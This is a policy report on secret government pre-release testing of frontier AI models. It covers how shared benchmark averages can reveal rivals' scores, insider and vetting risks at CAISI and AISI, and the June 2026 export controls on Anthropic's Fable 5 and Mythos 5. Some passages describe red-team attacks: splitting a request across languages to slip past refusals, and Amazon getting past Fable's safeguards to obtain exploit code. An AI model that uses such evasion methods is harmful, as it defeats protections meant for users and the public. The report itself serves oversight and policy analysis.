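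When test results are secret, outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. CAISI's own evaluation gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later gave GLM-5.2 24%. Outsiders can notice a difference like that and ask about the settings, but not when the benchmarks are classified, as the NSA's are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers, act as independent assessors. That would allow some checking while keeping the results secret, but buyers still couldn't see them.

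Smaller developers may be worse off than large ones. Under the executive order, a company that takes part may see assessments that the public can't. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the August briefing that companies left out of it could face a difficult choice about whether to join a process whose rules they hadn't read. A start-up also has less money to build private benchmarks, so it depends more on published ones. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, warned that keeping the framework secret could encourage distrust because of the risk of abuse and cronyism. Neither source cites a case in which officials gave a favoured company results they had denied to others.

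Developers publish some of the findings themselves. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But the developer decides what to include, and a buyer can't tell what was left out.

### Publishing foreign profiles and withholding domestic ones

CAISI had a practical reason for being more open about Chinese models than American ones. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from a public website and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It had made no promises to Z.ai or DeepSeek, and neither company had a log of the government's queries. American developers give CAISI unreleased models under agreements, and they might be less willing to do so if it published everything it learned from them.

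The result still favours American companies. Their sales staff can quote a federal agency on DeepSeek's weaknesses, while DeepSeek has no comparable account of the faults CAISI finds in unreleased American models. CAISI also reported strengths in Chinese models, finding that V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in the test. But even accurate reports can mislead buyers if officials publish those on Chinese models and hold back those on American ones, because buyers will learn far more about the faults of the Chinese models.

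Chinese developers also benefit from CAISI's tests, which show them for free where their models fail on private benchmarks, but they can't refuse to be tested. Anthropic has more control over what AISI can publish, because AISI needs the company's permission to test a closed model before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first, so AISI had no early test to report. No source links that decision to the results AISI had published in the spring.

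## One agency that sees every developer's models

CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each company knows its own models much better than CAISI does, but it can't test the other four companies' models before release. In a document for a January hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as a hub for technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. No public account describes CAISI passing one developer's secrets to another, so such leaks are only a fear so far, although simple arithmetic shows that some of them would work.

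### What only the tester can compare

Developers publish scores for their own models, but they choose the benchmarks and settings. A tester who gives five models the same private tasks, with the same tools and time limits, can rank them more reliably. Larkfield might know that Heron completes 60% of the tester's break-in tasks, but only the analyst's table shows that Heron is ahead of its four rivals. If Larkfield found out, it could raise its price or take longer over its next model. A company that learned it was behind could move engineers to work on catching up.

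Testers also learn when rival developers plan to launch. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given officials a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Some officials may therefore have known two competitors' launch plans at the same time. If Larkfield learned that a stronger model was due on 8 April, it could bring Heron's launch forward or get customers to sign one-year contracts before they saw the alternative.

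No developer can see shared weaknesses alone, either. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own model may not be able to try it on its rivals' unreleased models, but CAISI can. If the same prompt works on four models out of five, the four probably have something in common, and the fifth model's developer may have a defence worth copying. An attacker would be just as interested in that result, because one prompt would work against four models.

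The most valuable comparison would link a training method to an improvement. Suppose three of the five developers mention that they now train on simulated company networks, and their models show the three largest gains on break-in tasks. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so if the method made no difference, this pattern would still appear one time in ten. A scientist would want more evidence, but a research manager with $20 million to spend might consider the method a good bet. Testers may not know enough to make this comparison, since the public accounts of what CAISI and AISI received include no details of training data, though engineers could still mention a method in a meeting.

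### Questions, fixes and averages

A tester's questions can reveal one developer's secrets to another. If an official asks Larkfield's engineers whether Heron still refuses a request when the user splits it across four languages, they can guess that this trick worked on another model. Asking "Do you also generate your practice networks automatically?" is worse, because "also" suggests that a competitor does.

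Recommended fixes can reveal more, since they have to be specific to be useful. Testers who have seen five sets of safeguards know which ones held up. If they advise Larkfield to check whole conversations instead of single messages, they may be describing a rival's system. Nothing in the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the testers' reports to them contained a competitor's methods, but it would be hard to tell. Even the testers might not remember whether an idea came from a rival, a research paper or their own work.

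Averages look safer. Suppose CAISI tells each developer only its own score and the average for all participants. If n developers average A and yours scored s, the others average

(nA − s) / (n − 1)

If five developers average 60 points, their scores total 300. If your score is 50, the other four total 250 and average 62.5. The table shows the others' average with fewer participants when the overall average is still 60 and your score is 50.

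| Participants | Total points | Points left for the others | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 250 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 240 | 190 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 180 | 130 | 65 |
| 2 | 120 | 70 | 70, the rival's exact score |

With three participants, two of them can compare notes to get the third's score. If your partner scored 58, the remaining company scored 72.

Even when there are more participants, an outsider with no score of its own can work out individual scores if it knows when developers joined or launched new models. If a sixth developer joins and the average rises from 60 to 61 while the other five results stay the same, the total has gone from 300 to 366, so the newcomer scored 66. Similarly, if the average of five rises from 60 to 62 and only one company has launched a new model, that model scored 10 points more than its predecessor. Rounding gives some protection. If CAISI had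 rounded both averages in the first example to whole numbers, the newcomer's score could be anywhere from about 60.5 to 71.5.

The Kimi K3 assessment gives an average of 28.5 steps for leading American models. If that average covered two equally weighted models, a developer who knew that its own model had reached step 31 could work out that the other had reached step 26. The developer would need to know how many models were in the average to be confident of this.

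American competition authorities used to have a rule of thumb for such figures, described in *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. They saw little risk in a data exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, none supplied more than a quarter of it, and participants could not work out each other's data. An equally weighted average of five developers' data would meet the conditions on the number of companies and their shares, but would fail the last one whenever a known launch explained a change in the average.

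The Justice Department withdrew the rule in February 2023, and ITIF argues that nothing had changed to justify this. But economists have become less confident that averages and totals are harmless. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), an OECD background note, describes a model in which companies can collude almost perfectly using only combined sales figures, if each company can infer from them what its rivals are doing.

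### Hub-and-spoke exchange

In competition law, a hub-and-spoke arrangement lets competitors (the spokes) coordinate through an intermediary (the hub) without having to talk to each other. A typical hub is a supplier that passes information among the shops that sell its products, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the roundtable on Hub-and-Spoke arrangements* (2020). Knowledge could travel through a government tester in the same way, but the tester has a different purpose, and the harm that developers fear most is also different.

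Agri Stats, an American company that collected data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors, is an example of a private data hub. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) describes the government's allegation that the company's exchanges of information among these processors unreasonably restrained trade. Under a proposed settlement filed in May 2026, Agri Stats would have to stop sharing sales reports and other non-public price information among them. Restaurants and grocery stores could not get the data. A Justice Department official said it was a warning sign when companies gave their closest competitors information they considered too sensitive for the wider market.

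CAISI's position is similar in some ways. Five competitors deal separately with one body, and Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". If officials shared one developer's results with the others but not with the public, AI customers would be in the same position as the restaurants. The AI market also has features that the OECD associates with higher risk, including few companies and high entry costs. But models differ from one another and change every few months, which makes it harder for developers to coordinate.

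This structure alone does not prove an unlawful arrangement. American courts also look for a "rim", meaning a connection among the spokes. They may infer one if the companies had no legitimate reason to give the hub their information, or if each acted on condition that its competitors did the same. British courts ask whether the companies knew or could have foreseen that the hub would pass on their information to influence competitors' prices. Larkfield gives CAISI access to Heron for a safety test and expects confidentiality, so there would be no rim unless developers began using CAISI to communicate with one another.

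Exchanging averaged results could still be unlawful. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the court in a case about turkey producers that plaintiffs need not show that competitors exchanged individual companies' data, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). But suing the hub would be difficult if it were a federal agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that federal antitrust law didn't apply even to the Postal Service, because it is part of the government.

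Competition law is mainly concerned with information that makes companies compete less. Larkfield fears that a rival will use its results to catch up, which would hurt Larkfield but might give customers a better or cheaper product. But pooled results could also weaken competition. If Larkfield learned that nobody else would have a comparable model before the autumn, it could keep Heron's price high all summer.

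Governments have accidentally weakened competition before. Danish authorities published the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to make the market more competitive. The OECD reports that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and Denmark later removed the requirement. Concrete is much more uniform than AI models, and the authorities published prices rather than test scores. The OECD considers technical and safety information less risky if it is unrelated to what companies compete on. But a score on a hacking or programming test is both safety information and a measure of how good the product is.

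Sharing results with only some developers might not solve the problem either. When one Australian petrol retailer lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals still used, competition weakened and profit margins rose, according to a study that the OECD cites.

### Who can reach the pooled view

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House is taking a larger part in running it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026), which summarises a report by The Information, says that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI. If that timing is right, the invitation came before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May, though no source says whether those companies knew about it.

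According to the same report, the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave coordination problems with Commerce as the reason. In November, two former government officials told ABC News that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may have been a looser form of the October plan or a separate arrangement.

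Other people can probably access the pooled results too. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became CAISI's acting director. The officials in charge of AI policy also change quickly. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that influence was passing to a broader group as David Sacks, an architect of the administration's AI policy, stepped back and his colleague Sriram Krishnan prepared to leave.

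None of these accounts describes a White House official seeing a table of developers' scores, but someone who manages CAISI could presumably ask for one. Kratsios and Cairncross could also use such a table in their other work. Kratsios advises the president on science. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports, which would give him influence over how much of the comparison everyone else can see.

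The critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials might change or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, not that the findings might leak. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and neither would reduce the number of people with access to the results.

### The incumbent-advantage complaint

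Smaller companies have a different complaint, about the rules of testing more than the results. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework for pre-release reviews of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could help those companies stay dominant, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep some parts secret.

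Accounts differ on who had seen the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, concluded that the big companies were the ones that had read the rules. But Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies had attended the meeting on 4 August, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Probably a few small companies attended and most did not.

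Nobody has shown that the meeting gave any company a rival's test results, but knowing the rules can still be worth money. Suppose Larkfield has read that officials want a nearly finished model and a list of customers. It can prepare both and start its 30 days on time. A start-up that hasn't read the rules might submit an early version and lose six weeks waiting until the model is ready. If the model would have earned $2 million a week, the delay costs $12 million.

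The complaint is weaker for open-source developers if the framework covers only closed models, as people briefed on it said in August. But without the framework's text, those developers can't confirm this or find out whether officials plan to extend it.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, raises the concern that competitors of the "trusted partners" who get early access don't know what those partners have learned about the models. A large cloud company that was a trusted partner of three developers could compare three unreleased models weeks before its competitors could try any of them. Like CAISI, it would see models from several developers, though fewer of them, and it would have a commercial reason to use what it learned.

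### The case for one hub

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to have one agency test every developer's models. If a different agency tested each developer's models, a three-point gap between two models might come from the agencies' settings. GLM-5.2's two published scores on ExploitBench differed by that much. One agency can avoid most of that uncertainty by testing every model under the same conditions.

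Experts are also scarce. Splitting CAISI's budget of $10 million a year among five agencies would give each $2 million, and each would need its own specialists in hacking, biology and AI. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI has a lot to lose from a leak, so it evidently thinks the benefits of a stronger CAISI outweigh that risk.

Pooling also lets testers warn every affected company. If a jailbreak works on four models, CAISI can tell all four companies within a day, while separate agencies might each think they had found an isolated fault. CAISI can describe the prompt without saying whose model it first worked on, though each company would still learn that its model probably wasn't the only one affected.

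The security argument for a single agency is less clear. Suppose every testing office has an independent 2% chance each year of a serious breach that exposes everything it holds. If five offices each test all five developers, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single agency. That is a strong argument against duplicating the work. But if each of the five offices tests only one developer, a breach exposes one company instead of five, so the expected number of companies exposed each year is 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1, the same as the single agency's 1 × 0.02 × 5. The single agency is safer only if it spends the money it saves on better security, and a thief who broke in would also get its comparison of all five developers, which the separate offices would not have.

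## Staff risk, vetting and moves between government and industry

Staff at a testing agency can use their access to take its secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mention no leak by institute staff in their accounts of testing, so such leaks are hypothetical so far. But employees of a drug regulator and an AI developer have abused their access, and those cases show how a leak could happen.

### Four kinds of insider risk

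Suppose four members of the team that tested Heron each do something that costs Larkfield money. A spy copies the transcripts for a foreign intelligence service that has threatened his parents. A trader sees that Heron's scores are far better than investors expect and buys shares in a listed software company about to launch a product built on Heron. A talker mentions to an old friend that Heron is weak at ordinary programming, and the friend works for a rival. An engineer resigns in May and joins the same rival to build its safeguards. She takes no files and breaks no rules, but she remembers which developers' filters her team failed to get past.

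Security clearance works best against spies. Investigators check a person's identity and criminal record and, at higher levels, their finances and foreign connections, partly to see whether a foreign state could recruit or blackmail them. They have some chance of noticing the risk if, for example, a spy's parents live abroad.

The trader might pass the same checks, since she has no debts or foreign ties. A rule against holding such shares would be more useful, as would a record of which files she opened. The talker is loyal, and his employer could best limit the damage by telling him less. The engineer would pass any clearance check because she has done nothing wrong. A waiting period before her new job would help only if her knowledge went out of date in the meantime.

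### Trading on a regulator's secrets

Cheng Yi Liang was a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012), he used the agency's password-protected tracking system to follow drugs through the approval process. From 2006 to 2011 he bought shares when the news was good and bet on falling prices when it was bad. His profits and avoided losses totaled more than $3.7 million.

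The U.S. Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist Pleads Guilty to Using Insider Information* describes one of the trades. Clinical Data, a drug company, was waiting for a decision on an antidepressant called Viibryd. Between 6 and 20 January 2011, Liang bought 46,875 of its shares through accounts belonging to relatives and acquaintances. News of the approval came out after the markets closed on Friday 21 January, and the share price rose 65%, from about $15.03 at that day's close to about $24.76 when trading opened on Monday. Liang sold all 46,875 shares for a profit of about $384,300. By then, investigators had installed software on his office computer, and its screenshots showed him reading the Viibryd file.

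The FDA required Liang to declare his investments every year, including any asset worth more than $1,000. He left out the accounts he controlled and his earnings from them, about $1.04 million for 2009 alone. The false forms gave prosecutors a second charge, but the disclosure requirement had not stopped the trading. A background check at hiring would not have stopped it either, because Liang had worked at the FDA for about ten years before the trading he admitted began. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

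An AI tester would find it harder to do the same. Drug approval is a yes-or-no decision that can determine whether a small company survives, whereas a 60% success rate on break-in tasks means little to most investors. Google and Microsoft are also so large that one model's results would rarely move their share prices much. Advance knowledge of officials' decisions might be more profitable than knowledge of test results. For example, someone who knew that a problem found in testing would delay Heron's launch could bet against a listed company that depended on the model. Prediction markets have also taken bets on which company will have the best AI model, so a tester could profit even if the developer had no listed shares.

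The FDA also provides an example of careless talk. Gordon Johnston, a former deputy director of its generic drugs office, joined an industry association and secretly worked for a hedge fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission said he "tricked" a former colleague into sharing information about a generic version of Lovenox, a blood thinner, according to a summary in the Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye*. The colleague may have thought it was an ordinary professional conversation. AI testers have many such conversations. The institutes' staff spoke to Anthropic's staff every day in critical phases of testing, and some of them used to work together.

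### A theft from inside Google

A developer's own employees can steal much more than a tester can. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this period he was discussing a job with a young Chinese technology company and then setting up a company of his own. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer based on Google's designs. In December 2023 he copied the documents to his own computer and resigned within two weeks.

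In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. But in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts. He found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

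On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

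The court's final view puts Ding closer to an employee taking secrets to his next business than to a spy. A check designed to find foreign agents could easily have missed him when he joined Google in 2019. Reuters reports that he began stealing three years later, when the Chinese company was courting him. A government tester would have had trouble getting the same documents, since no public account of what AISI and CAISI receive mentions chip designs or the software that runs a developer's data centres.

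### Vetting and conflict rules at AISI and CAISI

The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that not all of its posts require national security vetting. It lists three levels for those that do. The Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) is the lowest. Security Clearance (SC) is for people who work with secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people with regular access to top secret material and includes a long interview about their life and finances. British civil servants must also pass a baseline check of their identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record.

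The requirements vary across three job notices: the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed to applicants on 30 September 2026, and two from job sites, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* and Jobijoba's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*. The residence periods for CTC and DV come from the careers page.

| AISI post | Vetting required | Usual UK residence needed |
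|---|---|---|
| Misuse red team | Baseline check; strong preference for people who could get CTC | None given for the baseline check; at least 2 years for CTC |
| Strategic awareness | SC, and willingness to undergo DV | At least 2 years for SC |
| Chemical and biological research | DV | At least 10 years |

Another notice from the AI Security Institute gives about five years for DV, so an applicant would have to ask which figure applies.

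AISI seems to base these vetting levels more on the danger to the country than on the value of a developer's secrets. It requires the most intrusive vetting for work on chemical and biological weapons. The misuse red team attacks the safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and its members may learn things that a criminal or a rival developer would pay for. Yet the team's job advertisement requires only the baseline check, and AISI says it will state any higher requirement in the advertisement.

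Nationality rules are also looser for technical staff. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, including jobs attacking developers' safeguards, and can sponsor their visas. Other posts are subject to the civil service's nationality rules, which people can meet with, for example, Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain.

General civil service rules cover shareholdings and waiting periods after leaving, which the red-team notice doesn't mention. British civil servants must declare shares that they or their immediate family hold if their official position could affect the shares' value. Under the Business Appointment Rules, the government can make a departing official wait before taking a job in industry, or restrict the official's dealings with former colleagues. These rules are strictest for senior people, although a junior tester may know more about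 how to get past a particular filter.

CAISI's employees are subject to American federal ethics law. With some exceptions, they can't work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse. Many federal employees have to file confidential declarations like the ones Liang falsified. An employee negotiating for a job with a developer must normally stay out of matters that affect that company. Former officials face permanent limits on representing a company to the government over specific matters they worked on, such as a contract, and senior ones face a one-year limit on lobbying their old agency. These limits on former officials cover contact with the government, so they wouldn't stop the engineer who tested Heron from using her experience at a rival.

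CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, which requires staff with security clearances. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a US clearance, so CAISI is less free than AISI to hire foreign researchers for its most sensitive tests.

AISI takes on both contractors and secondees (people on loan from another employer), according to its careers page. The government's baseline check applies to contractors and temporary staff as well as permanent ones, but a secondee from a company already has a job to go back to. If Larkfield's rival lent AISI an engineer for a year, he would be expected to return, and he would take a better understanding of Heron with him, however carefully AISI had vetted him. In the United States, the main conflict-of-interest statute generally doesn't cover a contractor's employees, so the agency has to write equivalent rules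 into the contract.

### The removal of Collin Burns

CAISI lost its chosen director in April 2026 in a dispute that concerned his former employer. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre but selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The only explanation a department official gave was that it had decided to move in a different direction.

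Axios said more bluntly that Burns had reportedly been pushed out after four days on the job. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts differ on whether he had started work. Mitchell's article first said he would leave CAISI, but that wording was later changed, according to a note at the end.

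Politics probably explains the decision better than worries about secrets. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a supply chain risk. None of these accounts mentions a fear that Burns would pass information to Anthropic or judge its models too leniently. Security vetting would also not have been needed to find out where he used to work, since researchers normally list past employers on their CVs.

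But Burns did have a potential conflict of interest. When Commerce chose him, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced testing agreements, and he had worked for both. If he had stayed out of every decision about either company, he would have had almost no part in CAISI's main work on American models until Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May. The usual alternative is to sell any shares, declare the past job and let someone else make the decisions that affect the former employer most. None of the reports says whether Burns owned shares in either company or whether Commerce considered such an arrangement.

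His two successors came from outside the AI companies, but both were in a position to learn about all five developers. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Arvind Raman, who became acting director when Fall left in July, had been an engineering dean at Purdue University, according to Axios.

### Moves in both directions

The administration did not exclude everyone who had worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, is CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer. His position suggests that officials objected to Burns's link with Anthropic in particular. Some of the centre's early leaders came from within government, including Mark Latonero, its first head of international engagement, who was recruited from a White House AI office.

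AISI's red-team notice advertises that applicants will work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These former staff know where to look for weaknesses because they have seen how developers build and test their models. They may also know their former employers' secrets, which can then reach government before a test begins. For example, a former Anthropic engineer who suggests a test of OpenAI's filters could be drawing on information Anthropic considers confidential.

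Officials also move to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, led it when Anthropic signed its 2024 agreement, and she later joined the company. Such moves are common in Washington and don't imply that she disclosed anything, but hers shows why another developer might worry about what it tells the institute. The plan to send three CAISI officials to the White House, which Reuters reported in October, is different because they would still work for the government.

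Senior people have also left posts at AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, its former research director, who are both quoted on its careers page. People in such posts probably hear about more than one developer's weaknesses, and they keep that knowledge when they leave.

Testers publish some of what they learn. AISI's red team, for example, has published papers on automated attacks, poisoned training data and ways to defend fine-tuning services. If a former member uses a published method at Larkfield's rival, Larkfield loses nothing, since the rival could have read the paper. Unpublished judgements are harder to deal with. If an engineer saw a certain filter fail on three unreleased models, she might avoid it in her next job without telling anyone why. Larkfield could hardly prove that she had used its information, and she might not be sure herself whether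 she had.

Secrecy rules and political risk have not stopped some other people around the institutes from talking to reporters, including the former officials who spoke to ABC News and the sources who described the secret framework to Axios. None of them is known to have revealed a developer's test results.

### Tighter vetting and a small pool of experts

Requiring DV for everyone who tests an unreleased model would be the simplest way to tighten vetting, but its usual ten-year residence requirement would exclude many applicants before anyone assessed their character. Suppose 40 people who could do the red team's work apply, and 25 of them moved to Britain within the past ten years. DV would cut the pool to 15. SC usually requires two years' residence, so if 10 of the 25 arrived within the past two years, it would leave 30.

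Stricter checks also turn away some honest people. Suppose one applicant in 500 is working for a foreign state, and a new check would catch half of these spies but wrongly reject 4% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it would stop one spy and reject about 40 honest people. That could be worthwhile for a post with access to five developers' unreleased models and the safeguards around them, but it would not be for a post running public benchmarks on models already on sale.

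Losing experts matters because less skilled testers produce weaker tests. Transformer describes CAISI as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would have excluded Christiano as well as Burns, along with most people who have experience building frontier models. A less drastic rule could keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year. A former Anthropic engineer at AISI could then still test models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though these compete with his old company's models.

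Waiting periods for people who leave would protect know-how better than stricter clearance would, and they are affordable if the government pays for them. AISI's red-team job notice lists salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 for most recruits. Six months' pay for someone earning £115,000 is £57,500, so ten leavers a year would cost £575,000, or about 1% of AISI's budget. Recruitment would be a bigger problem than the expense. A young researcher who plans to spend two years in government before joining a developer might not accept the job if it meant another six months away from research.

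After a six-month wait between jobs, most of the launch dates and test scores an employee knew would be out of date. The wait would do less to protect the design of a developer's safeguards, which can stay the same through several models. An agency could reserve longer waits for the few people who see those designs and let everyone else move freely.

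## How test findings lead to export controls and release limits

Officials can use what they learn about a model to restrict its sale without sharing that information outside government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The finding that prompted the order came from Amazon, not from a government test. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards afterwards, which probably helped get the controls lifted. Two weeks after the order, officials who had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch asked the company to limit who could use it.

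### From a finding to an order

A finding leads to a restriction only if it reaches an official with the legal power to impose one. Suppose CAISI's testers discover that Heron helps with break-ins even when its safeguards are on. They tell the head of the centre, who briefs the commerce secretary. The secretary's lawyers find a law that seems to cover the model, and he signs an order. All of this can happen within the Commerce Department, which contains both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls.

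Most export controls appear in public regulations that apply to every company. BIS can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

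An is-informed letter can also involve fewer agencies than an ordinary licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau doesn't necessarily consult them before sending a letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that it had not consulted them in Anthropic's case. Fewer people may therefore question a mistaken finding before it leads to an order.

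Export law applies inside the United States too. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If Larkfield received a letter covering Heron, it would need a licence before its Canadian engineers could work on the model.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them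 found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told officials about the release date several times and heard no objection.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it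 stood to lose from what followed.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. People on Anthropic's side said the company was told at 1 p.m. to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no earlier sign that the government saw a threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

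The company's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but talks stalled two days later. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

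Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, points out that Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Lutnick gave no criteria for deciding when either condition is met.

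CAISI's part in this is known mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a strong interest in quoting a favourable verdict. But if the verdict also covered the old safeguards, the government's own testers thought highly of protection that Commerce had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

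Some of the correspondence leaked. Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter on 16 June, and Axios obtained the one from 26 June. Anthropic said the first letter gave no details of the security concern, so its publication revealed little about what Fable could do.

### How dangerous the finding was

Anthropic argued that Amazon had shown nothing special about Fable. In Amazon's tests, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so American export controls could not keep that ability out of China. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

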